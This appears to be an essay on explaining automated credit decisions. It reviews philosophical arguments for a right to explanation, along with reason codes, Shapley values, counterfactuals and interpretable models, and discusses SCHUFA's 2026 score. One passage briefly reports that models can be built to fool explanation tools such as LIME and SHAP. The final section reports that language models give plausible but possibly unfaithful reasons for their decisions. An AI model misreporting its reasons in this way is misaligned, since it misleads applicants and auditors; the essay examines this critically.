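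They also expect people to see a system that appears to give reasons as an agent, and to blame it when they should blame its makers. This conflicts with the proposal that Herbert's software should give him reasons, but the conflict is partly about wording. Herbert needs to know what April's ranking was based on, and he can learn that without the software referring to itself as if it were a colleague.

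Lima and colleagues support these predictions with related research but don't test them. People in the bail experiments blamed programs that explained nothing, so those results can't show that explanations increase blame. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by showing two groups the same refusal, giving only one group the counterfactual explanation, and asking both how much they blame Ruth, Paul and the bank.

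Lima and colleagues recommend asking, before development begins, whether a system needs to be explainable at all, and favouring models that people can understand from the start over explanations added afterwards. They also recommend that developers test any explanations on the people who will receive them, and that organisations record who decided what at every stage, from the first plan to later audits. They want binding regulation as well, because companies are unlikely to accept enough responsibility voluntarily. The records may matter most for Ruth, since a simple model would show how she got 61 but not who chose 65.

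The bank could instead write, "We set our cut-off at 65, and we count missed payments whatever their cause. Our loan officer reviewed your file and decided against an exception." Together with the number of payments Ruth missed, this gives her much the same information as the counterfactual, but it presents the refusal as something the bank did. The letter should say who set the cut-off as well as who reviewed the file, because mentioning only the loan officer would put Paul back in the crumple zone.

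## Is a person who is refused owed reasons?

Ruth would find it useful to know which entries lowered her score and who set the cut-off, but that alone doesn't mean the bank owes her this information. Some laws already require lenders to give reasons. Whether those laws are right, and whether employers and landlords should give reasons when no law requires it, depends partly on whether refused applicants have a moral claim to an explanation. Philosophers have defended several versions of that claim, but they disagree about why decision-makers owe an explanation. One thinks they owe it mainly to the public, not to Ruth.

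### Speaking up for oneself

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) opens *The Right to Explanation* with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the police arrest for an offence nobody will name. He can't defend himself, and he couldn't have avoided the arrest, because he doesn't know the rules. Her real-world example comes from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

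Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules that govern them, planning their conduct around those rules, and getting mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest in institutions that people can't realistically avoid.
3. Nothing short of an explanation protects the interest adequately.
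4. Explanations don't cost too much.

For Vredenburgh, a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do that protects an important interest without imposing too great a burden. So if all four premises are true, people have a right to an explanation.

The third premise is open to doubt, because evidence of wrongdoing might be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, took a personality test for each, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that one word. Vredenburgh considers applicants whose fathers weren't lawyers. Most wouldn't know what "red" was supposed to measure or whether it had anything to do with the job. They would need the employer's reason for using the test to see that it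 was a bad one.

The fourth premise faces a dilemma. The same simple explanation for every applicant may be too vague for anyone to use, but tailoring one to each applicant would be expensive. Vredenburgh responds that decision-makers need only state the main rules, the reasons for them, and general facts about what tends to produce the outcome. Experts should also help people use this information for free, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

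She supports this with the example of Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could find the mistake in their own debt notices without any details of how the system had handled their case.

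That works when the rule causes the error. But suppose one of the three missed payments on Ruth's record belongs to another woman with the same name. Telling Ruth that the bank counts missed payments wouldn't reveal the mistake, but listing the entries it counted would. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations when more depends on the decision, and she considers a single credit decision weightier than a single employer's response to an application.

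A more basic objection is that Ruth's interest is in having errors corrected, and an explanation is only one way to achieve that. If an independent inspector checked every file and formula, Ruth would have less need to check anything herself. *No right to an explanation* goes further and denies that people have a right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. Vredenburgh concedes that reasons are useless without some way to appeal, and that it's sometimes better to give people more routes to a job or a loan than more advice about the only route. Her argument is therefore most persuasive when nobody else is checking and the applicant has few alternatives.

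### Making sense of a refusal

In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that respecting people's autonomy, their ability to run their lives by their own values, requires giving them the information they need to exercise it. Some of this information helps people act, for instance by paying off a debt or trying another lender, and some helps them interpret their situation even if they can't change it. A bank that withholds both kinds from Ruth fails to respect her autonomy.

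The second kind of information matters even to someone with no use for self-advocacy. Suppose Ruth has decided never to borrow again, so she has nothing to contest or plan. She might still wonder whether to feel ashamed, resent the bank or put the refusal down to bad luck. Without knowing why the bank refused her, she can't tell which response makes sense.

But people want to make sense of many things that nobody has a duty to explain. A man whose girlfriend leaves him would understand his life better if she told him why, but she may not owe him that. The bank could say that it is equally free to choose its customers. One can reply that banks are powerful and that their refusals do more damage, but then the argument for a duty depends heavily on power and damage, and not on respect for autonomy alone.

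### Deciding with care

A judge who decides whether to grant bail by flipping a coin, and says so, has hidden nothing from the defendant but has still wronged him. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) use this example to argue that decision-makers owe people due consideration as well as disclosure. Due consideration means deciding in a way that responds properly to the person's moral claims.

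From this they argue that decision-makers often have a strong reason to avoid opaque models, though other reasons may outweigh it. Decision-makers must not ignore readily available evidence in someone's favour or rely on evidence that it would be wrong to use, such as an applicant's race, so they must take reasonable steps to check that they are doing neither. They often can't check this if nobody can work out which rules a model follows.

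In one of their hypothetical cases, a defendant with a long criminal record gets a high risk score. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his past crimes and that surgeons have since removed it. The scoring tool cannot take this into account, so a judge who followed the score would treat him unfairly, even if the tool were highly accurate on average. A real example of the other failure is Amazon's hiring system, which the company abandoned after discovering that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's soccer".

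Ruth's hospital stay resembles the tumour, except that it bears less directly on the future. If Paul finds a note about the stay and ignores it, the bank has not considered her properly, and a letter stating exactly how many points she lost for each missed payment wouldn't fix that. If he weighs everything carefully and then sends her a one-line refusal, he has considered her properly, though she has no way of knowing it. So this argument is about how the bank should decide, and it doesn't by itself show that Ruth is entitled to a letter.

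An obvious objection is that the best way to respond to people's claims is to get the decisions right. Suppose an opaque model misclassifies 80 of every 1,000 defendants and a simple one misclassifies 100. A court that chose the simple model would treat 20 more people wrongly, which hardly seems more considerate. Grant and colleagues accept that accuracy is part of due consideration. But they point out that opaque models may do worse in use than in testing, and cite research in which interpretable models, whose rules people can inspect, often performed about as well. If so, courts will seldom have to give up that much accuracy to use an interpretable model, though they may sometimes have to.

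In another thought experiment, software copies individual jurors so well that it always reaches the verdict they would have reached, by the same rules, so accuracy is not in question. A court selects twelve jurors, sends them home and runs the copies. Grant and colleagues think this would wrong the defendant, because the decision to punish someone should come from moral agents who deliberate and take responsibility for it. They acknowledge that a legal right to a jury of one's peers may explain part of the unease. It is less obvious that a refused borrower is entitled to anyone's deliberation, especially if the loan is small.

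### Answering to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, focuses more on the power of whoever refuses than on the person refused. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. He argues that using power well isn't enough to make it permissible, and that the powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge, which they get when the people they govern authorise them.

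His next premise is that neither condition is met unless the public can find out whether it is. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 special litter constables by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She can't show that the town chose her, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you. His final premise is that the public can check on the powerful only if the powerful can explain how they reach their decisions.

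Lazar thinks decision-makers must explain their decisions as well as justify them. A bank could prove that it was right to refuse Ruth without telling the public who decided, by what rules and on what evidence. But he thinks decision-makers owe this explanation mainly to the political community, so it needn't be addressed to Ruth, and they can often provide it for a whole system instead of for each decision. It should allow a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether decision-makers are exercising their power properly.

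This helps with the worry that people who know the rules will game them. If a fraud office told every claimant what triggers an investigation, dishonest claimants would adapt. Lazar answers that officials can explain such a system in confidence to the public's representatives. Ruth's bank might likewise satisfy him by showing its methods to a regulator. Ruth could then receive the same two-sentence letter as before.

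Lazar's argument may apply less to a bank, because a bank is a private company. He distinguishes three kinds of power. The state acts in the community's name, while some companies act on its behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law. Ordinary companies have market power only because the community allows it, and he accepts that the full procedural standards may not apply to them. A lender deciding how to use its own money seems to belong to this last group. His argument is therefore much stronger against Robodebt than against Ruth's bank, though the case against a private company is somewhat stronger when a large part of the economy relies on its score, as SCHUFA hopes will happen with its own.

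### What a reason commits its giver to

Schauer, who argued that all evidence rests on generalisations, also pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. The reason "you missed three payments this year" applies to everyone who did. By giving it, the bank commits itself to refusing the next such applicant too, even if that applicant is the branch manager's cousin, unless it can point to a relevant difference. Reasons can therefore restrain the bank even if Ruth throws her letter away.

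A bare score also commits the bank to something. If it writes, "Your score is 61. We require 65," it can't consistently approve someone else with 61 on the same day without giving a further reason. That is stricter than many human officials would accept. But the commitment covers only scores. The bank has said nothing about how it treats facts such as missed payments or hospital stays, so it could refit its formula next month and give the same file a 66 without contradicting anything it told Ruth. If the letter gives the score but not the cut-off, the bank has committed itself to almost nothing.

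The score also determines which applicants count as alike, since the bank treats everyone with 61 points the same way, however they reached that total. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* observes that courts rarely face exactly the same question twice, so they can't use "treat like cases alike" to decide when to follow an earlier ruling. A loan officer has the same problem, because two applicants always differ in some way. A stated reason at least shows which similarity the bank considers important, so that someone can dispute it.

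Being bound by one's reasons can lead to wrong decisions. Schauer's later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* describes the formal parts of legal reasoning as "somewhat resistant to always doing the right thing in the particular case". A bank that sticks to what it said about missed payments will sometimes refuse people it ought to accept. A bank may also give reasons too vague to constrain its later decisions, such as "insufficient creditworthiness". Judges often avoid the commitment. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any.

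Ruth also can't easily hold the bank to its word, because she sees only her own letter. Somebody would have to compare hundreds of files to discover that the bank approved another applicant with three missed payments. The commitment is more useful to a regulator, which fits Lazar's view that explanations matter mainly to the public.

### When results matter more than reasons

None of these arguments shows that every decision needs an explanation, and some of the best counterexamples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and their patients were right to take it. According to Grant and colleagues, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors very often cannot explain how their diagnostic methods work. He thinks they can still meet their duties of openness to patients, because they have no duty to disclose that sort of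 information.

Most of us would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. A plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Some writers conclude that insisting on understandable medical AI even when it is less accurate could be a "lethal prejudice".

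Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond that preferring accuracy alone could also lead to deaths, because a system's accuracy benefits patients only if doctors and patients interpret its output properly. In a review, Blackman finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

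Lazar accepts that we can sometimes tolerate opacity in medicine but says the conditions that make it tolerable are often absent elsewhere. In medicine, researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients in a well-run health system have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. A bank can test its score only on the borrowers it accepted, just as employers see only how the people they hired perform. The bank's interests also partly conflict with Ruth's, because it would rather refuse several good borrowers than accept one who defaults, and she may be one of the good ones.

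Other critics doubt that an explanation is what people need. In a passage that Grant and colleagues quote, the philosopher Maya Krishnan finds it "worrying" that people attach so much importance to interpretability without adequately understanding what it means. She thinks interpretability is usually a means to some other end, which people can often reach more directly. For example, someone who suspects a bank of discriminating against women can compare how often it refuses men and women with similar finances. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* makes the related argument that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from some systems, and that we should judge the systems by their outcomes.

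This is a good argument against demanding explanations for everything, but it is weaker when the problem is in one person's file. If the bank mistakenly records another woman's missed payment in Ruth's file, its refusal rates may still look fair and its predictions may still be excellent. Ruth is the person most likely to spot the error if the bank tells her what it counted against her.

### Are human reasons any better?

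If Paul refused Ruth without software, he would probably give her a reason, but it might not be the true one. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they made a decision. For reasons like this, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than we accept from people.

Lazar replies that the demand for reasons never depended on knowing what anyone was thinking. A loan officer can show which procedure he followed, what evidence he used and whether he was authorised to decide. Organisations could provide the same information about software. This answers much of the objection, but it requires accepting explanations that leave out a human official's private motives. If Paul dislikes people from Ruth's district but keeps careful notes, the procedural record may look impeccable.

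Grant and colleagues accept that their argument also counts against relying on human judgment when it is likely to be biased or careless. They deny that this justifies using opaque models, because an interpretable model is a third option. It may predict as well as a human or an opaque model, and its owner can inspect its rules, whereas no one can inspect Paul's.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. One argument for this is that we can usually make sense of other people by asking what they believe and want, whereas software may fail in ways we would never guess. Grant and colleagues mention a résumé-screening tool that learned to favour applicants called Jared, presumably because a star employee had that name. Human recruiters have prejudices too, but an experienced colleague would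 know roughly which ones to look for and wouldn't think to check for a preference like this.

Giving a reason can also change how a person decides afterwards. If Paul tells Ruth that he counts only recent missed payments, he will probably feel some pressure to apply the same rule to the next applicant, if only to avoid looking like a hypocrite. His reason becomes more accurate because he tries to follow it. A program that adds an explanation to a score doesn't normally adjust its next score to match. People who read the explanation may still expect the system to follow it, as they would expect a colleague to.

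I would not rely too heavily on this difference, since Paul may keep giving the same respectable reason while deciding on other grounds. The bank can also make the commitment the program lacks. If it tells customers that missed payments stop counting after two years, it can test whether the formula works that way and correct the formula if it doesn't.

### Ruth's loan and a queue of scans

The objections have little force against giving Ruth reasons. Her bank's formula adds up weighted entries, so the bank can tell her what lowered her score without making the formula any less accurate. The refusal affects her seriously, and she may know of an error or omission that nobody at the bank can see. So she has a good claim to learn which entries counted against her, what the cut-off was, and why the bank treats missed payments as it does. She has no comparable claim to the program's code or to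 an account of Paul's private thoughts, and her claim to reasons doesn't entitle her to the loan.

Her claim would be harder to assess if the bank had a model that nobody could interpret but that let it approve 30 more reliable borrowers out of every 1,000 applicants. Those 30 people would then lose their loans so that Ruth could have an explanation. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque procedure that distributes harms or entitlements when the stakes are high, and she treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law. Someone who thinks of a loan as a benefit could accept a rougher explanation. Before choosing, the bank should at least find out whether an interpretable model would lose those 30 borrowers.

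Suppose a hospital has 200 breast scans to read and uses a score to put the most suspicious ones first. Radiologists read all 200 within three days, and one woman's scan is number 150. She would gain little from knowing why. The hospital hasn't refused her anything, she has no behavior to change, and the staff want to find any cancer as much as she does. They can also check the score against what they find, because they read even the scans it ranks last. By Vredenburgh's test, the right to an explanation doesn't apply when so little is at stake.

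The hospital would still have duties in running the queue. Its managers should be able to tell the public how they tested the score and on which patients. If a doctor has noted a lump in a patient's referral and the software can't read referrals, due consideration requires someone to move her forward. If the radiologists had time for only 150 scans and left the rest for three months, the hospital would in effect be refusing the woman at number 151 a timely result, and she could reasonably ask why.

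## How is a score turned into reasons?

Ruth's bank uses a simple formula that awards points for four factors and adds them up. She gets 22 of a possible 40 points for her payment record, 18 of 30 for the amount she owes, 9 of 15 for the length of her credit history, and 12 of 15 for how rarely she has applied for credit recently. Her total is 61, four short of the cut-off. (The figures are invented.) The bank wants to tell her the main reason for the refusal. It could look for the factor on which she did worst, but it first has to decide what to compare her scores with.

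### One scorecard, two main reasons

If the bank compares Ruth's points with the maximum, she lost 18 on payment record and 12 on amount owed, so her payment record is the main reason. If it compares them with the average for all its applicants, she is 8 points behind on payment record and 9 behind on amount owed, so the amount she owes is the main reason.

| Factor | Ruth's points | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Behind the maximum | Behind the average |
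|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 22 | 40 | 30 | 18 | 8 |
| Amount owed | 18 | 30 | 27 | 12 | 9 |
| Length of history | 9 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 12 | 15 | 9 | 3 | −3 |
| Total | 61 | 100 | 78 | 39 | 17 |

Lenders usually state such results as reason codes, which are short standard phrases like "too many missed payments". In *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, accepts two ways of choosing them. A lender may compare the applicant with the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

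Suppose the people who only just pass at Ruth's bank average 27, 20, 10 and 9 points, or 66 in total. Ruth is 5 points behind them on payment record and 2 behind on amount owed. The bank could truthfully give either factor as its main reason, depending on which of the two accepted methods it used.

Comparing Ruth with the average of all applicants shows where she is unusual, and comparing her with the average of those who barely passed shows what separates her from people who got the loan. Comparing her with the maximum mostly shows which factors carry many points, so a factor worth 40 points will be at the top of many people's lists. This comparison also counts recent applications against Ruth, though she did better on them than most.

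With only four factors, the bank could list them all and the order would matter less. But the regulator doubts that more than four reasons help an applicant, so a bank using a formula with 40 factors would leave most of them out of the letter. The order also matters to Ruth because her hospital stay explains the missed payments but not the debt. If the letter mentions only the debt, she has no reason to bring up her illness.

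Reason codes can be terse. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. But it must name the factors that actually counted, even one like "age of automobile" whose connection with repaying a loan may be unclear to the applicant. The rule requires the explanation to be faithful to what produced the output, but doesn't require the lender to justify using a factor.

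### Shapley values

Data scientists often explain more complicated models by dividing a score among the entries that produced it. Many use a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

To apply it to Ruth, start with an applicant about whom the bank knows nothing. The best guess at her score is the average, 78. Then reveal Ruth's factors one at a time and note how much each one changes the expected score. The change may depend on what came before, so repeat this for every possible order (there are 24 orders of four factors) and take the average. For a factor *i*, the formula is:

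$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *S* is a group of factors revealed before *i*. The term *v(S)* is the average score when the factors in *S* have Ruth's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants in general. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

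On Ruth's scorecard, revealing her payment record replaces the average of 30 points with her 22, so the expected score falls by 8. The drop is the same in all 24 orders because the other factors contribute the same points whatever her payment record is. Her Shapley values are therefore −8, −9, −3 and +3, the differences between her points and the average for each factor. They add up to −17, the difference between her score of 61 and the average of 78.

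This assumes that learning one factor doesn't change the bank's guesses about the others. Some versions of the method do revise those guesses. If people with poor payment records also tend to owe a lot, those versions would attribute part of the loss on amount owed to payment record instead.

Shapley's rule guarantees that the parts add up to the whole, but someone still has to choose the comparison group. If the bank compares Ruth with applicants who only just passed, her values become −5, −2, −1 and +3, and payment record is first again.

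### Four more points

Ruth may care less about why she scored 17 points below average than about how to gain the four points she needs. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling people what would have changed their result. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The lender can work this out by running its formula on altered versions of the file, without revealing the formula.

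Suppose that owing 1,200 euros less would raise Ruth's points for amount owed from 18 to 22, bringing her total to 65. The bank could tell her this. It could also truthfully tell her that without the three missed payments she would have had 31 points for her payment record and a total of 70. Of the two, she can act only on the debt, because she can't go back and pay last spring's instalments on time. Full marks for recent applications would raise her total only to 64.

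For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, though they accept that the smallest change isn't always the most useful and that several alternatives may help more. To find the smallest change, a lender has to compare unlike things, such as euros of debt and years of credit history. The usual solution is to measure a change in each factor relative to how much that factor varies in the lender's data.

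Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, show why the choice of reason is somewhat arbitrary. In their example, 5,000 dollars of income is equivalent to a year in the job in one lender's data, while the figure is 10,000 dollars in a competitor's. An applicant might qualify with either 8,000 dollars more income or one more year in the job. Each lender recommends whichever change is smaller on its own scale, without considering which would be easier for him. The first lender counts the extra income as 1.6 years, so it tells him to wait. The second counts it as 0.8 years, so it tells him to earn more.

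He may also be unable to change one factor at a time. If he finds a better-paid job, his time with his employer goes back to zero, and he may fail again for that reason. Ruth could run into similar trouble if she pays off the 1,200 euros but meanwhile applies to other lenders and loses three points for recent applications. She would be back at 62, and the letter about her debt did not mention this risk.

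The formula may also change, because lenders regularly refit their models. Ruth could do everything in the letter and find that 65 points is now harder to reach. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues therefore want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep if the applicant makes the change. That would protect Ruth, but it would also require the bank to lend on a formula it had since found to be wrong.

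A counterfactual can be accurate and useful and still leave out what Ruth most needs to dispute. Her missed payments took nine points off her score, more than twice her shortfall. If the letter mentions only her debt, she has no occasion to bring up the hospital. Barocas and colleagues point to a worse case, in which a decision depends largely on something like race and the explanation mentions only what the person can change. A bank could easily give a counterfactual and also state its principal reasons, which is the older practice. Barocas and colleagues think stating reasons comes closer to justifying a decision, because people learn from it what the lender held against them, whereas from a counterfactual they learn what to do next.

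Since the lender chooses the counterfactual, it might also tell Ruth how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning how to get a cheaper one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that the software itself limits the choice, since nearly all existing methods produce only one type of sufficient reason. Paying off 1,200 euros would be sufficient for Ruth but not necessary, since a longer history might also get her to 65.

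### When explanations of the same model conflict

Ruth's bank can see how its formula works, but a neural network may combine thousands of entries in ways nobody can follow. Analysts therefore use separate methods to explain its output. LIME, one of the most popular, makes many slightly altered copies of a file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple additive formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP is based on Shapley values. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change in one entry would change the output.

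These methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 of them had often run into such conflicts. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models, including a neural network that sorted 4,937 defendants into high and low risk using seven facts about each. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite order for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit data with 20 facts about each of 1,000 applicants. They also tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, the simpler technique behind many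 credit scores.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, as it was with the two letters to Ruth. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to an entry, and in a simple additive formula that sensitivity is the same for everyone. A Shapley value also depends on how far the person's entry is from the average, so one would expect the two to rank factors differently even if both were calculated perfectly.

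Complex models add a further difficulty because their factors interact. Suppose a model deducts 12 points only from people who have both missed payments and large debts, and we compare someone who has both with someone who has neither. If we add the missed payments first, the score doesn't change until we add the debts, so the debts account for all 12 points. In the other order, the missed payments do. Shapley's rule averages the two orders and assigns 6 points to each factor. But a counterfactual would show that fixing either problem restores all 12 points. Both answers are correct, but a person who reads only the Shapley result will underestimate what she could gain by paying off the debts.

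Some conflicts do come from errors, since LIME's simple formula may fit the model badly and a method that relies on samples may use too few. Practitioners usually can't tell which kind of conflict they have. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 percent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do.

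*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods of explaining their scores agree more. This would spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company whose model discriminates by race or sex can deliberately make both tools' explanations look harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but a regulator would be unwise to clear a model based on its explanations alone.

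### Models that people can read

If explanations of complex models are this unreliable, a lender could instead use a model that people can understand without one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should do this from the start. An explanation of an opaque model is typically a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the original 90 percent of the time, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation without knowing it.

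An imitation that closely matches a model's output may still use different factors. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of the COMPAS risk tool and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this didn't follow. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of the output of a model that doesn't.

Her argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model. A Shapley value isn't meant to replace the model, and the statement that Ruth lost nine points because of missed payments is true even though it leaves out most of the formula. But such statements are easier to check when the model is simpler.

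Like Grant and colleagues, Rudin thinks that readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones, particularly when the data are meaningful and well organised, as in a credit file. Her main example is again COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well.

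The short model also has fewer entries to mistype. If a clerk mistypes one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can also see what the three rules omit. According to Rudin, COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this and so may not realise they have to weigh it themselves.

Rudin, who has worked on many high-stakes problems, says she has never come across one that required a completely opaque model, but this is one researcher's experience. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models are often more accurate. Part of the disagreement may be about the data, since a model that reads free text or images has no short list of entries. New arrests are also hard to predict by any method, so a simple model that matches a complex one there may not match it in lending. A bank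 would have to build both and compare them on its own loans.

When an organisation buys its scores, there may be little incentive to make the scoring rules simple enough to read. The seller can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but few customers would keep paying for three rules they could memorise.

A readable model doesn't determine which reason to put first, either. Ruth's scorecard is about as readable as a model can be, and the bank could still choose between her payment record and her debt. But because the scorecard is readable, the bank could avoid the choice by sending her the whole table, which would let her compare her points with the maximum or the averages, as she liked.

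### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

The credit bureau SCHUFA has tried something close to this on a national scale. On 17 March 2026, after Europe's highest court had ruled on its scores, it replaced a method that used about 250 pieces of data with one that uses twelve criteria. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that people can now recalculate their own scores without statistical training. Consumers used to see only a general score, not the industry scores that companies used, so the score an applicant saw might not be the one the lender used. SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent credit score.

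The published points let people work out how much an event lowered their score and how long the effect will last. A settled payment default, for example, gets 100 points at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two, still well below the 264 for a clean record. Anyone with an open default gets no score. SCHUFA now also counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing loan offers lowers the score less.

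Other people's summaries of SCHUFA's list differ, however, so readers need the list itself. Huertas includes the consumer's age but doesn't mention time at an address, while Expatica, a website for people living abroad, includes time at the current address. The complaints vzbv collected about house moves suggest that Expatica is right to include it.

In those complaints, several people's scores also fell when the new system arrived, though they had changed nothing about their finances. One man said his score had gone up under the old system and crashed a day later under the new one. Neither a list of criteria nor the entries in his file would explain the drop, because only the formula changed. SCHUFA correctly warned that the old and new scores aren't comparable, but a person who has gone from "excellent" to "acceptable" will compare them anyway. A useful explanation would show him how his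 old file scores under both formulas.

Another man scored 695 out of 999, despite having no debts and more than 300,000 euros at his disposal. None of the criteria that Huertas lists covers savings, so the score couldn't have reflected the money. The published criteria help him somewhat, because he can see that the score leaves out savings and can tell a lender about his. His case doesn't show that the score predicts badly, since a score can be wrong about a rich man with a short record and still rank most people well.

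Rudin's case for simple models depends on whether the new score does rank borrowers well, and SCHUFA should be able to check. It could take past borrowers, pair each one who defaulted with one who repaid, and count how often each scoring method gave the higher score to the borrower who repaid. If the old method got 80 pairs in 100 right and the new one 79, the public would have gained a readable score with very little loss of accuracy. If the new one got only 70, lenders would refuse more reliable people and accept more who default. (These numbers are invented.) No such comparison is publicly known. Huertas gives no accuracy figures, and in June 2026 vzbv was still asking how anyone could make sure that the models and their data were valid. SCHUFA's switch shows that a large credit bureau can adopt a short, public formula, but for now its effect on the accuracy of the bureau's predictions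 is not publicly known.

### Letters from a language model

A bank could also use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write to Ruth. It would produce a fluent, courteous letter in seconds and could adapt it to her vocabulary. How much she should trust the reasons in the letter depends on where they came from.

In one arrangement, the language model itself assesses Ruth's file, recommends a refusal and then explains why. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, arguing that the model has no access to a record of what led to its recommendation. It produces the explanation the same way it produced the recommendation, piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far. If the letter cites her debts, that may be because refusal letters usually mention debts.

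Asking for reasons can change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between gambles, such as one with a 70 percent chance of 100 dollars. They asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a short mathematical reason. The request affected all the models' choices. The effect was small for models trained in mathematical reasoning and larger for ordinary conversational models, which typically came closer to maximising the expected payoff when they had to give a brief reason.

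This result comes from gambles rather than loan files, and developers have since released newer models. But it suggests that if a bank's system makes 1,000 decisions without reasons and later generates reasons for the refusals, some of those decisions might have been different had the bank asked for reasons at the start. The bank should at least request each decision and its reasons together, although even then the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

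Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input. Suppose the letter says that Ruth's debts led to the refusal. A tester deletes the debts from her file and runs the model again. A recommendation to grant the loan would support the explanation. If the model still recommends refusal, the debts may have made no difference.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this works well for language models. The same model can give different answers to the same file, so one changed answer proves little. The tester would need to run the file many times with and without the debts. If the model refused 90 times in 100 with the debts and 88 times without them, that would count against the explanation. Models also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, and may fill gaps from what they learned in training. In some of the studies Herrewijnen and colleagues review,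 models still classified texts as positive or negative after researchers had removed every word that expressed a feeling.

That last result may mean that the test is poor, because the altered text was unnatural and the model guessed, or that the explanation was unfaithful, because the words it cited weren't needed. Recent work therefore gives good reason to doubt these explanations but no reliable estimate of how often they are false. Herrewijnen and colleagues wrote an opinion paper, and other researchers may judge the tests less harshly. But a bank that has to state its actual reasons can't rely on a method whose accuracy nobody knows how to measure.

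The second arrangement is safer. The bank's scorecard produces the 61 points, ordinary software works out the shortfalls, and the language model only puts them into words. The bank can then check the letter against a table, and it needs to, because language models sometimes leave things out or add causes when they restate sound explanations. For example, the table shows 22 points out of 40 for payment record. If the model writes "your unstable finances led you to miss three payments", it has added a cause that isn't in the file and, in Ruth's case, is false.

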